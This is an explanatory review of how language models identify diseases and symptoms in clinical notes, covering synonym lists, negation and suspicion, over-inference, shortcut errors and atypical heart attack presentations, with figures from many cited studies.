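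Misspellings are a problem for any fixed list of terms. VTExt, a rule-based program that looks for symptoms of blood clots in primary care notes, cannot handle them, as its developers acknowledge in *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes*. Plain descriptions are even harder to handle, because nobody can list them all in advance. For example, one doctor may write that a child's feet appear small, and another that the child wears shoes meant for a toddler.

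### What a language model adds

A language model learns which expressions occur in similar contexts, so it can connect phrases that have no words in common. The review *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as an example and describes models as better than rule-based systems at handling paraphrase. In *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer*, a model recognised symptoms in wording that was rare or absent in the notes researchers had labelled for testing. Models can usually handle misspellings too, because the web text they are trained on contains many.

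Drug names may be less reliable clues. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) shows that models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese drugs when asked what the drugs contain. It also cites an earlier study by Gallifant and colleagues, who found that models can make mistakes with brand names when they have seen the standard names more often. If "Glucophage" is the only sign of diabetes in a note, a model that doesn't connect it with metformin will miss the disease.

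### Synonym lists in the prompt

Researchers can also put synonyms in the prompt, as Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *irAE-GPT* to find the side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors (cancer drugs such as pembrolizumab). These drugs can make the immune system attack healthy organs, which may lead to hepatitis, colitis (inflammation of the bowel) or pneumonitis (inflammation of the lungs).

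The researchers ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the records of 442 patients: 100 from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 70 from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and 272 from clinical trials sponsored by the drug company Roche. For each side effect, they prompted the model to say whether one of the drugs had caused it in the patient. The prompts gave alternative terms in brackets for some side effects, such as "neuropathy (neurotox, neurotoxicity)". In a pilot with 30 patients, more detailed descriptions consistently improved results.

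The models found about 57% of the side effects at Vanderbilt, 86% at UCSF and 92% in the trials. The Vanderbilt figure may be lower partly because of how the researchers combined each patient's notes, which numbered 264 on average. They counted a side effect as present only if the model flagged it in enough notes. The threshold was 6 notes for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 18 for GPT-4o, whereas one note was enough at UCSF and in the trials. A high threshold removes isolated false positives, but it also misses patients whose doctors mentioned the side effect only a few times, or mostly in words the model did not recognise.

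Bejan and colleagues traced many of the false negatives to the prompt. The models failed to connect "liver inflammation" and "developed grade 2 elevated LFTs" (moderately raised results on liver blood tests) with hepatitis, and the prompt's list for hepatitis contained neither expression. A lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the first miss, because any medical dictionary defines hepatitis as liver inflammation. The models may have treated the list as complete. The second expression is more ambiguous, since gallstones or cancer in the liver can also raise these results.

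The researchers suggest that GPT models may also find some medical terms harder to recognise because they split words into fragments before processing them. For example, "neuropathy" becomes "neu", "rop" and "athy". The evidence for this is weaker than for the gaps in the list, because the researchers give examples of the splitting but do not connect it to particular errors.

A synonym list also depends on what reviewers count as a case. Reviewers at Vanderbilt labelled colitis and diarrhea separately, while those at UCSF used one label for both, so the UCSF prompt listed diarrhea under colitis. A patient with diarrhea but no diagnosis of colitis could therefore count as a colitis case at UCSF but not at Vanderbilt.

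### Notes in Portuguese and Spanish

Synonym lists did not prevent errors at a university hospital in Salvador, Brazil. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (2026), de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues tested five models on the records of 155 cardiology patients and 174 infectious disease patients. The models searched each group's records for 14 features, such as diabetes, stroke, fever and cough. Every prompt included synonyms and real-world examples for each feature.

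The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. Qwen-32B, an open model, did best, averaging 89% in cardiology and 91% in infectious disease. GPT-4o mini scored 86% and 90%, and the other three models scored between 76% and 86%.

One record contained the entry "HAS - hipertensão arterial sistêmica", which gives the Portuguese term for high blood pressure as an abbreviation and in full. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-32B detected the condition, but the other three models, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x7B and LLaMA 8B, missed it. The prompt listed the term, so a gap in the list cannot explain the error. The researchers had merged all of each patient's notes into one text, so the models may have overlooked the entry among other material. They also ran the open models in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy,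 although Qwen-32B detected the condition in that form.

Models sometimes missed diabetes when a note mentioned regular metformin use without naming the disease. One record said the patient denied having diabetes but listed long-term metformin use and a hemoglobin A1c of 7%, which is in the diabetic range. GPT-4o mini, LLaMA 8B and Qwen-32B classified this patient as diabetic, which the researchers counted as correct, and the other two models did not.

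Errors were common for features that doctors describe in many ways. Balanced accuracy ranged from 70% to 91% for "tumors", a category covering both benign and malignant growths, and from 53% to 88% for pain.

The test may have been somewhat easier than ordinary use. The human reviewers labelled the records using lists of common Portuguese expressions, including 12 for high blood pressure, and the prompts also listed typical wording. A case described in unusual words could therefore be missing from both the reference standard and the models' answers. The researchers also used keyword searches to add 32 patients with uncommon features, which favours patients whose doctors used the expected words. They corrected some labels after comparing them with the models' answers, but they refined the prompts on the same records.

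De Jesus and colleagues suspect that models trained mainly on English perform worse in Portuguese. But all their notes were in Portuguese, so they cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the wording. Language was no obstacle in one simple case from *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification*, a Spanish study of children's medical reports. A doctor had written the usual name of tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease, followed by "comprobada" ("confirmed"). A keyword system, two older types of language model and Llama 3 all identified the disease.

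### Descriptions of rare features

Doctors who suspect a rare genetic disease list the patient's unusual features, because the combination can point to a particular gene. Many use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue that gives each feature a standard name and arranges the names from general to specific. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (Shyr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RARE-PHENIX, a system built to produce such lists automatically.

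The system first uses a language model to mark phrases in the notes that describe features. For each phrase, it retrieves the ten HPO terms closest in meaning, and a language model picks one or returns "none". For example, "near sighted" becomes "myopia". A ranking program then puts the terms most useful for diagnosis at the top.

Shyr and colleagues tested the system on 16,357 notes from 143 patients at Vanderbilt. The reference standard was the list of HPO terms that clinicians had chosen for each patient in a national programme for undiagnosed diseases. With LLaMA-2-70b, converting phrases to standard terms raised precision from 25% to 43% but barely changed recall, which went from 70% to 71%.

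The researchers reviewed 271 false negatives. They attributed 97% to how clinicians had documented the features and 3% to the system failing to extract a clearly documented term. In one case, the reference term was "short foot" and the note read "both feet appear to be small". In another, the reference term was "failure to thrive" and the doctor had written "severe growth retardation". Sometimes the system chose a related or more general term, and some features were not in the notes.

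Shyr and colleagues conclude that documentation, not extraction, causes most of the errors. But the 97% includes both features that the notes describe in other words and features that nobody wrote down. A better model might connect small feet with "short foot", but no model can find an unrecorded feature, so the 97% does not show how many of the misses a better model could prevent. Some features may be missing because the researchers used only notes from before the programme evaluated each patient, and its clinicians may have first noticed those features during the evaluation.

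A difference in level of detail can also count as two errors. If the reference standard lists "focal seizure" and the system answers "seizure", the score includes a false negative for the missed specific term and a false positive for the general one, although the system found the right kind of problem. Shyr and colleagues report that such mismatches were a main source of false positives, along with common symptoms such as nausea that the clinicians had not considered worth listing.

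### Evidence without a name

Cases are hardest to detect when no word or phrase stands for the disease and the reader has to infer it from drugs, measurements or test results. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters in emergency care. They gave models the information available when patients were admitted to a Boston hospital and asked for a list of diagnoses. The main test included only recorded diagnoses that another model had judged directly supported by a finding such as a scan or a blood test.

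Only 43% of these diagnoses appeared word for word in the material the models received. Without extra training, general and medical models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, recovered 37–65% of the diagnoses that appeared word for word but 3–31% of the others. A small model that the researchers trained on similar records recovered 56% of the diagnoses that did not appear word for word.

These figures probably overstate how often a model would miss a disease in an ordinary phenotyping study. The models had to list diagnoses without being told which ones to look for, whereas a phenotyping prompt usually names the disease. But the large gap between the two groups of diagnoses suggests that models depend heavily on the disease's name appearing in the note.

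*MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to phenotyping. A model received a discharge summary and one medical concept, usually a diagnosis, and had to decide whether the summary supported it. The researchers looked for hard cases. They drew the positive examples from diagnosis and procedure codes that hospital coders had assigned but that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3, had both judged unrelated to the summary. Reviewers with medical training then checked the examples, which left 352 positives and 471 negatives.

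The best models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude-fable-5, had an F1-score of 0.62. This score is a poor measure of performance on ordinary records because of how the researchers chose the examples, but it shows that recent models still fail on many of the cases that older models got wrong.

The prompt also made a large difference. When instructed to consider implied conditions, for example that a body mass index of 37 may indicate obesity, GPT-5 found 175 of the 352 positives. Without that instruction, it found 85. The instruction also raised false positives, but only from 86 to 102, so precision improved from 50% to 63%.

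Even with the instruction, GPT-5 missed half of the positives. One summary listed calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide. Doctors give calcium acetate to dialysis patients to control phosphate, valganciclovir to transplant patients to prevent viral infection, and furosemide to remove excess fluid. The reviewers concluded that the combination implied kidney failure, but GPT-5's answer was that the summary did not explicitly mention kidney failure. Furosemide alone was weak evidence because doctors also prescribe it for heart failure, so the model had to consider the drugs together.

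### When a model reads too much into a note

A model that accepts indirect evidence will find more cases, but it may also report diseases that the evidence doesn't establish. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of error in a system that labels research texts with biomedical concepts, including concepts that the text only implies. The system used two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers sorted all 104 apparent false positives from 20 passages by hand. The clinical examples in the table are invented.

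| What went wrong | Share of the 104 | A similar error in a clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| Context over-generalisation: the model treats a partial finding as a whole condition | 29.8% | One high blood pressure reading becomes hypertension |
| Inferential overreach: the model adds a causal step that the text doesn't support | 26.9% | Breathlessness after a cancer drug becomes drug-induced pneumonitis |
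| Missing gold: the model is right and the reference standard is incomplete | 17.3% | The reviewer overlooked a mention of hepatitis |
| Lexical triggering: a keyword leads the model to an associated concept | 10.6% | "Seen by the stroke team" becomes stroke |
| Granularity mismatch: the label is too broad or too specific | 10.6% | "Liver disease" becomes cirrhosis |
| Semantic scope shift: the model picks a concept of a different kind | 4.8% | Delirium becomes dementia |

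Over-generalisation and overreach together made up 57% of the apparent false positives. The shares may be quite different in clinical notes because the passages came from research articles about biological processes and the sample was small.

Stricter checking can remove some of these errors, but it can also remove correct labels. In another part of the study, the system labelled 228 research abstracts with HPO terms. Precision and recall were both 53% after the first stage. Further stages of checking raised precision to 71.3% but lowered recall to 45.4%.

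Bai, Cui and Finkelstein found something similar with clinical notes in *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They asked Llama 3.3-70B to find heart and lung symptoms in 93 sample notes, and they counted only symptoms that the notes stated explicitly. With a simple instruction, the model had a recall of 92% but a precision of only 38%. Adding symptom definitions raised precision to 51% and lowered recall to 86%. Also telling the model not to make assumptions raised precision to 57% and left recall unchanged.

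Before that last instruction was added, the model had reported an abnormally fast heartbeat in a patient with a heart rate of 90, which is normal for an adult. The researchers then used a more elaborate system on another 500 notes and also tested a second model. The most common errors still came from assumptions, such as inferring high or low blood pressure from the numbers alone.

Bai and colleagues discouraged the kind of inference that Yang and colleagues encouraged, and both groups improved their results. Yang and colleagues' case definition included implied conditions, whereas Bai and colleagues counted only conditions that a note stated.

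A case definition can also require a particular cause, as in the search for side effects of cancer drugs. Overall, about 41% of the GPT models' positive answers about individual patients were correct. Bejan and colleagues reviewed 261 notes with apparent false positives. In 186 (71%), the patient did have the condition, but the notes gave another cause or none. Another 44 (17%) mentioned conditions that were only possible or hypothetical, or that someone else had. In 22 (8%), the model was right and the human reviewers had missed the side effect.

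Near-synonyms may have added to the false positives. The Vanderbilt reviewers used "arthralgia" and "joint pain" as separate labels, although arthralgia is the medical term for joint pain. If a reviewer chose "arthralgia" and the model answered yes to both, its yes for joint pain counted as a false positive. In a test on individual notes, GPT-4o's precision was 40% for arthralgia and 4.5% for joint pain. Joint pain also has many causes other than cancer drugs, so the duplicate labels probably explain only part of the low precision for joint pain. When the researchers grouped side effects by organ system, GPT-4o's F1-score on these notes rose from 0.57 to 0.66.

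Inferring diabetes from a metformin prescription can reduce missed cases but add false positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, and for 20 of them the only sign in the notes is a metformin prescription. Another 10 patients take metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and do not have diabetes. If a model makes no other errors and never infers diabetes from metformin, it finds 80 of the 100 cases with no false positives. If it always makes the inference, it finds all 100 cases but adds 10 false positives, so its precision is 100/110, or about 91%. Most disease registries would probably accept those 10 errors to find the other 20 patients, but a researcher recruiting for a diabetes drug trial might prefer to check the metformin users' blood tests first.

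## Why do models report diseases that a note only mentions?

The only heart attack in the invented admission note was the father's, and real notes also contain many mentions that aren't diagnoses of the patient. For a contest in 2010, i2b2 labelled the medical problems in a set of hospital notes by their assertion status. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of tests that reuses this task, lists six labels: present, absent, possible, present only under certain circumstances, something the patient may develop later, and someone else's. According to counts in *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025), 32% of the 12,592 mentions in the contest's test notes had a label other than "present", so a program that treated every mention as a diagnosis would get those wrong.

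### Six ways to mention a disease

The lines in this table are invented. Each mentions pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, but none establishes that the patient has one now.

| Status | Line in the note | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | "CT chest: no PE." | The scan found no clot |
| Suspected, or to be ruled out | "Sudden SOB, r/o PE, CT ordered." | Nobody knows yet |
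| Past | "PMH: PE 2015, off warfarin since 2016." | The patient had a clot years ago |
| In a relative | "Mother had PE after surgery." | The clot was the mother's |
| Listed as a possible diagnosis | "DDx: pneumonia, PE, pericarditis." | PE is one of three candidates |
| Copied from a template | "Risks discussed: bleeding, infection, PE." | Nothing about this patient |

"SOB" is shortness of breath, and "DDx" introduces a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms.

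Recent models usually recognise when a note plainly says that a finding is absent. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested them on 12 alert words, such as "fracture" and "infarct", in radiology reports from a Taiwanese hospital group. GPT-5.3 Chat caught 98.8% of negated alert words in ordinary sentences and 97.2% of those in shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis". Gemma 4, an open model, caught 97.4% and 81.5%. Ward notes are usually less uniform than radiology reports, so models may do worse on them.

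Denials are harder for models to interpret when the sentence goes on to mention a disease. De Jesus and colleagues found that their models often produced false positives on sentences such as one where a patient denies a family history of heart disease but adds that a grandfather had a heart attack. The denial covers only the first half of the sentence, and the heart attack in the second half is not the patient's. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) gives an example that combines more statements in one sentence. The patient denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's lipids "remain elevated". The right answer is no for a heart attack but yes for high lipids, which the sentence mentions only as a condition for treatment.

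Reference answers can contain the same mistake. Stinard's test has 400 questions about the records of 43 patients, and software wrote the first version of the answers. Eight of those answers wrongly listed a disease from the family history section as the patient's own.

Doubt is harder for models to classify than denial. Kocaman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the assertion status of a medical problem mentioned in a passage. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on i2b2's labelled examples. The table shows F1-scores for five of the six labels, omitting "conditional", which the researchers did not score separately for these two models.

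| Status | Mentions in the test notes | GPT-4o | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| Absent | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Someone else's | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 |
| Possible | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 |

The researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells models for this task. They also disguised the medical terms before sending the text to GPT-4o, because i2b2's rules forbid sharing the notes with cloud services. Disguising the terms may have lowered GPT-4o's scores. But even the trained model scored lowest on "possible". Clinicians express many degrees of doubt, from "likely" to "cannot exclude", and the labels require a cutoff somewhere among them. One of i2b2's examples of "possible" describes a small stroke, "likely embolic from carotid artery". The stroke is certain and only its cause is in doubt, so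 a model also has to identify what the doubt applies to.

The shorthand for a suspected disease is also ambiguous. "R/o PE" usually means that the doctor still has to rule out a pulmonary embolism, but some clinicians use "r/o" to mean "ruled out".

i2b2's six labels include none for a past disease, so these scores are no guide to how often models mistake old illnesses for current ones. Whether a past illness counts depends on the case definition. Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, asked whether each of 100 patients had ever had a stroke. A stroke ten years ago made the right answer yes, whereas it would be no for a researcher counting strokes during the current admission. Their model found 3 of the 6 patients with a stroke and wrongly reported one in 11 others. The researchers traced many of the disagreements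 across the five conditions they studied to incomplete criteria in the prompt, and stricter criteria improved both precision and recall.

"History of" has no fixed meaning either. A "history of PE" normally refers to a past event, but a patient with a "history of diabetes" nearly always still has it. The labelling rules in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* give the tag "History of" to "longstanding urinary incontinence" in a list of past conditions, although the patient may well still have it. A program that discarded everything with this tag would miss such cases. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, a newer model, GPT-5.2, still mixed up past and current findings in some notes.

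Templates can repeat the same misleading mention across many notes. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* points out that templates and copy-paste functions have added redundant text to clinical notes. If a hospital's template puts "Risks discussed: bleeding, infection, PE" into every surgical note, a model that mistakes the risk of PE for a diagnosis in one note may do the same in all of them. Requiring several positive notes before counting a patient as a case removes isolated errors, but it would not remove this repeated one.

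Standard advice and plans can also cause false positives. A rule-based tool for Singapore clinics, described in *Validation of a Natural Language Processing Algorithm for Detecting Infectious Disease Symptoms* (2018), sometimes recorded a symptom as present when the doctor had only told the patient to watch for it. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* used a language model to identify patients who lived in care homes. Three of the model's 21 false positives at one hospital system were patients who had only been recommended for future placement.

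### Lists that doctors read differently

Some lines in a note have no single correct reading. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, studied notes on patients who came to five Japanese primary care clinics with a fever or a suspected infection. Three physicians labelled symptoms, vaccinations and dates of onset in 773 notes, and the researchers kept 151 for testing. Hand-written rules had an average F1-score of 0.685. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 18 worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.875. Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers trained on 500 of the notes, scored 0.906, though its lead over Claude could be due to chance.

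Many of the language models' remaining errors came from lists that end in one negation, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." The patient may have neither symptom, or may have diarrhea without nausea. Another example was "Abdominal pain and vomiting. Wheezing negative." The full stop suggests that the patient has pain and vomiting, but a hurried doctor may use full stops as commas. Yoshihara and colleagues concluded that human experts would also struggle to agree on such lines. English notes have the same problem when the negation comes first, since "no fever, cough" can describe a patient with or without a cough.

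Reporting diarrhea counts as a false positive if the reviewer decides that "negative" covers the whole list, and leaving diarrhea out counts as a false negative if the reviewer decides that the word covers only nausea. Only one physician labelled 106 of the 151 test notes, so for most of them one person's reading became the correct answer. A more capable model can't tell from the line alone which reading is right, although a prescription for a diarrhea drug elsewhere in the note might settle it.

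The Singapore tool handled lists with a fixed rule, under which symptoms on the same line could all receive the same status. This rule caused errors when a doctor typed the whole visit on one line, but that was rare in those clinics. The tool assigned the right status to 97.2% of the symptoms it had correctly found. The same rule could be much less accurate in a hospital where doctors write in paragraphs.

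### Pulmonary embolism in Calgary

*Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such mentions in complete hospital records. Six nurses reviewed the charts of 10,066 adults admitted to Calgary hospitals between 2017 and 2022. They looked for pulmonary embolisms that had developed in hospital and were connected with the patient's care, and found 40, a prevalence of 0.4%. Patients who already had an embolism on arrival counted as negative.

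The median record contained about 17,000 words, so the researchers cut the records into fragments and selected the relevant ones. One filter kept fragments with keywords such as "PE" and "blood clot", which left a median of about 6,900 words per patient. The other kept fragments that resembled ten example sentences about embolism, which left about 220 words. In half of the tests, the models also received information from the discharge summary. Four small open models then answered yes or no and gave a reason. The table shows their results with the keyword filter and the discharge summary, and the results of a search by diagnosis codes.

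| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 87.5% | 98.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.5% | 98.1% | 14.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 97.8% | 14.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 50.0% | 99.0% | 15.3% |
| Diagnosis codes | 14.5% | 99.9% | 37.5% |

The codes missed most of the cases. Every model except Phi-3 found nearly all of them, but even Gemma produced about five false positives for every true positive. Phi-3 found every case when it received the shorter text from the other filter, so it probably missed cases here because of the length of the input or the choice of fragments.

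Almost all the errors were false positives, partly because the condition is rare. Gemma wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the 10,026 patients without it, but that was about 160 people, four times the number of true cases.

Rarity doesn't explain why the models chose those particular patients. Cheligeer and colleagues reviewed the errors and describe several causes, though they don't give a count for each:

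- The models read past events as current. In one case, a model treated an old clot in a leg vein as evidence of an embolism, although the note described successful treatment and no recent clots.
- They frequently read a suspected embolism as a confirmed one.
- They confused pulmonary edema, which is fluid in the lungs, with pulmonary embolism.
- They took blood thinners as proof of an embolism, although doctors also give these drugs to prevent clots.

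The keyword filter may have contributed. It kept a median of 310 fragments per patient, which is a lot for such a rare condition. "PE" can also stand for pulmonary edema, and many clinicians use it as a heading for physical examination results, so some of those fragments were probably unrelated to clots.

The discharge summary helped most of the models. With the keyword filter, it raised Llama 3's positive predictive value from 8.9% to 14.3%, although sensitivity fell from 100% to 87.5%. The summary probably helped because it usually records whether the suspicions in early notes were confirmed.

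In some of the false positives, the model may have identified the disease correctly. A model that recognised an embolism but missed that the patient had arrived with it would still be wrong under this case definition. The nurses also labelled patients as negative if doctors had treated a suspected embolism but the chart contained no test confirming it. Some of those patients may have had an embolism.

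### Alcohol, smoking and false reports of drug use

A model may also report a condition because the note mentions something that often accompanies it. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied this error, known as shortcut learning, in the part of a note that covers a patient's habits and living conditions. One invented example reads "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use." The models had to find mentions of drug use and classify them as current, past or none.

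The researchers measured the false positive rate (1 minus specificity), which here is the share of notes without evidence of drug use for which the model reported current or past use. The table gives the rates for Llama 3.1 70B by whether the patient drank or smoked.

| Prompt | Drinks or drank | No known drinking | Smokes or smoked | No known smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
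| With three worked examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.1% |
| With up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.3% | 20.0% |
| With a warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |

With plain instructions, the model wrongly reported drug use in two thirds of the notes about drinkers. The warning told it to judge each habit separately and to extract only what the note stated. Asking it to reason step by step worked better for drinkers and smokers, but it still made a false report in a third of the notes about drinkers. Med42, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, did worse than the general model when given three examples, with a false report in 66.9% of the notes about drinkers. Training a smaller Llama on similar notes cut its rate of false reports for drinkers from 73.1% to 32.4%.

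To test whether the mentions caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted the references to alcohol. The 70B model's rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The mentions therefore had a modest effect, since the rate was still far above the 28.8% for patients with no known drinking. Some of the remaining gap may come from references to smoking in the same notes, or from other differences in notes about drinkers.

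Errors also differed by gender. Among drinkers, the 70B model with plain instructions wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. Among smokers, the rates were 66.7% and 50.9%. Men and women with no known drinking had almost the same rate. The percentages for drinkers are consistent with only 104 notes about men and 41 about women, so chance could account for much of that gap. But the smaller Llama had a similar gap after training, with rates of 36.5% for men and 22.0% for women. Another model, Qwen-72B, made more errors about female drinkers than about male drinkers. The researchers didn't test whether changing only the patient's gender in a note would change the answer, so the cause could be something else in the men's notes.

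Sakib and colleagues chose to measure the false positive rate because a false record of drug use can stigmatise patients and worsen their care. A prompt that discourages assumptions may also make a model miss real drug use, but the study did not report sensitivity, so its results can't show how often that happened.

### Why yes or no is the wrong question for a suspicion

A note that reads "r/o PE, CT ordered" doesn't give enough information to answer yes or no to the question "Does the patient have a pulmonary embolism?" Suppose that 100 notes contain this line and that 15 of the patients turn out to have an embolism. The line is the same in every note, so a model can't use it to tell which patients those are. A model that always answers yes produces 85 false positives, and one that always answers no produces 15 false negatives.

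The problem grows when a researcher combines a patient's notes and counts the patient as a case if any one note is positive. If the model marks Monday's note positive because it mentions a suspected disease, the patient remains a case even if Tuesday's scan is clear.

The less harmful answer depends on what each error costs. If *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease, answering yes has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive, and answering no has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a false negative. Yes is the better answer when:

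*p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

When an alert prompts a doctor to check a patient, missing an embolism might be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%, so a suspicion with a 15% chance of being right should count as yes. Weng and colleagues designed their labels for alerts, so they kept "R/O pneumonia" as a possible finding. A researcher who considers both errors equally bad should use a threshold of 50% and count the same suspicion as no. The threshold might reasonably be higher still for a label such as drug use, which can stay on a patient's record from one clinic to the next.

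A yes-or-no prompt leaves this threshold to the model. Allowing the answer "uncertain" would keep suspected cases separate, as long as the model used it to report the doctor's doubt and not low confidence in its own answer. Under the geriatric labelling rules, human reviewers make this distinction by marking a syndrome as "Suspected" only if the writer of the note suspected it, and recording their own doubts as "Low confidence".

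Cheligeer and colleagues recommend their models for screening, with a chart review to confirm each positive. Mistral flagged fewer than 300 of the 10,066 patients, so nurses who read only those charts would have found all 40 cases. A hospital that published Mistral's positives as its embolism count would have reported about seven times the true number.

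## What happens when the patient's illness does not look typical?

The woman in the invented admission note had nausea and fatigue but no chest pain. Suppose her discharge summary says "inferior STEMI, stent to RCA". A STEMI is a type of heart attack, so a model that recognizes the abbreviation can label her correctly without using her symptoms. A model that receives only the admission note has to infer the heart attack, and it may treat "denies CP" (chest pain) as evidence against it.

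An atypical presentation does little harm when the model only has to find a diagnosis that a clinician has written down, but much more when it has to infer the diagnosis. It can also delay the written diagnosis. Doctors more often recognise a heart attack late when the patient has no chest pain, according to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026), which the main international cardiology societies share. The first notes from such a patient's stay are therefore less likely to name the disease.

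### Heart attack without chest pain

Canto, Rogers and colleagues studied 1,143,513 people treated for heart attacks in American hospitals between 1994 and 2006 (*Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation*). Of these, 42.0% of the women and 30.7% of the men had no chest pain. The overall figure was 35.4%, according to I.M. Matters' *Different MI presentations between the sexes diminish with age, observational study finds* (2012). The registry's broad definition of chest pain included pressure or tightness in the chest and pain in the arm, neck or jaw.

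Suppose a prompt tells the model to count a heart attack only if the note describes chest pain. Then:

Sensitivity = (share of true cases with chest pain) × (share of those cases that the model finds)

A model that found every heart attack patient with chest pain but none without it would have a sensitivity of only 64.6% in this registry (58.0% for women and 69.3% for men). If equal numbers of women and men had heart attacks, the model would find about 16% fewer cases in women, and a researcher might mistake that for a real difference.

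Researchers could impose this requirement by accident if their prompt describes a heart attack by its usual symptoms and the model treats the description as a checklist.

Two newer registries give different upper limits. *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients* (Altstidl, Günes-Altan and colleagues, 2025) covers 888 patients at a German hospital who had a heart attack without ST elevation. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (De Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,501 patients at 15 Brazilian hospitals who had heart attacks with or without ST elevation.

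| Registry | Patients | Symptom that the prompt requires | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All | Chest, arm, neck or jaw pain | 64.6% |
| Germany | All | Chest pain or pressure | 81.0% |
| Germany | Women | Chest pain or pressure | 75.7% |
| Germany | Aged 80 or over | Chest pain or pressure | 74.6% |
| Germany | With diabetes | Chest pain or pressure | 74.0% |
| Brazil | All | "Typical" chest pain | 60.3% |
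| Brazil | All | Any chest pain | 89.7% |
| Brazil | All | Chest or upper abdominal pain | 95.2% |

In the Brazilian data, removing the word "typical" from the prompt would raise the ceiling from about 60% to about 90%. Doctors there called pain typical if it was behind the breastbone or over the heart, with at least one other classic feature, such as heaviness or spread to the arms. Mills and colleagues advise against using the words "typical" and "atypical". Studies have found that symptoms labelled atypical are more common among women, and the label may delay diagnosis.

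The ceiling also depends on who wrote the note. Emergency physicians in Brazil recorded 3.2% of patients as having neither chest nor upper abdominal pain, while cardiologists who assessed patients by video or phone recorded 11.0%. The cardiologists worked in a later period and noted symptoms during the consultation, whereas the researchers took the emergency physicians' findings from charts, so better record-keeping may explain some of the gap.

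The evidence on which patients lack chest pain is fairly consistent for older people and weaker for the other groups. In the American registry, the difference between women and men was largest under the age of 45 and almost disappeared from 75 onwards. But *Gender Differences among Elderly Patients with Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* found that 22.2% of elderly women with a STEMI had no chest pain, compared with 12.3% of elderly men. In a registry in Augsburg, Germany, typical chest pain was about equally common in both sexes, at 86–87%, according to *Trends in comorbidities and risk factors of patients*. An earlier analysis of 5,900 Augsburg patients, *Do patients with diabetes with new onset acute myocardial infarction present*, found typical chest pain less often in people with diabetes, but the difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Most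 women, older people and people with diabetes do have chest pain during a heart attack, so a model that requires it will still find most of their cases but miss more than it should.

The missed patients also tend to be sicker. In the German registry, 4.2% of patients with chest discomfort died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of those whose main symptom was breathlessness and 11.5% of those with only other symptoms. A researcher who counted only the patients with chest discomfort would underestimate the death rate, which was 5.3% for all 888 patients.

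### Illnesses that resemble a heart attack

A model could rely on troponin instead of chest pain. It would find more heart attacks, but it would also mislabel people with other illnesses, because troponin rises in pulmonary embolism, stroke, severe infection and inflammation of the heart muscle. Troponin can also rise after hard exercise, and it may be high all the time in people with chronic heart or kidney disease.

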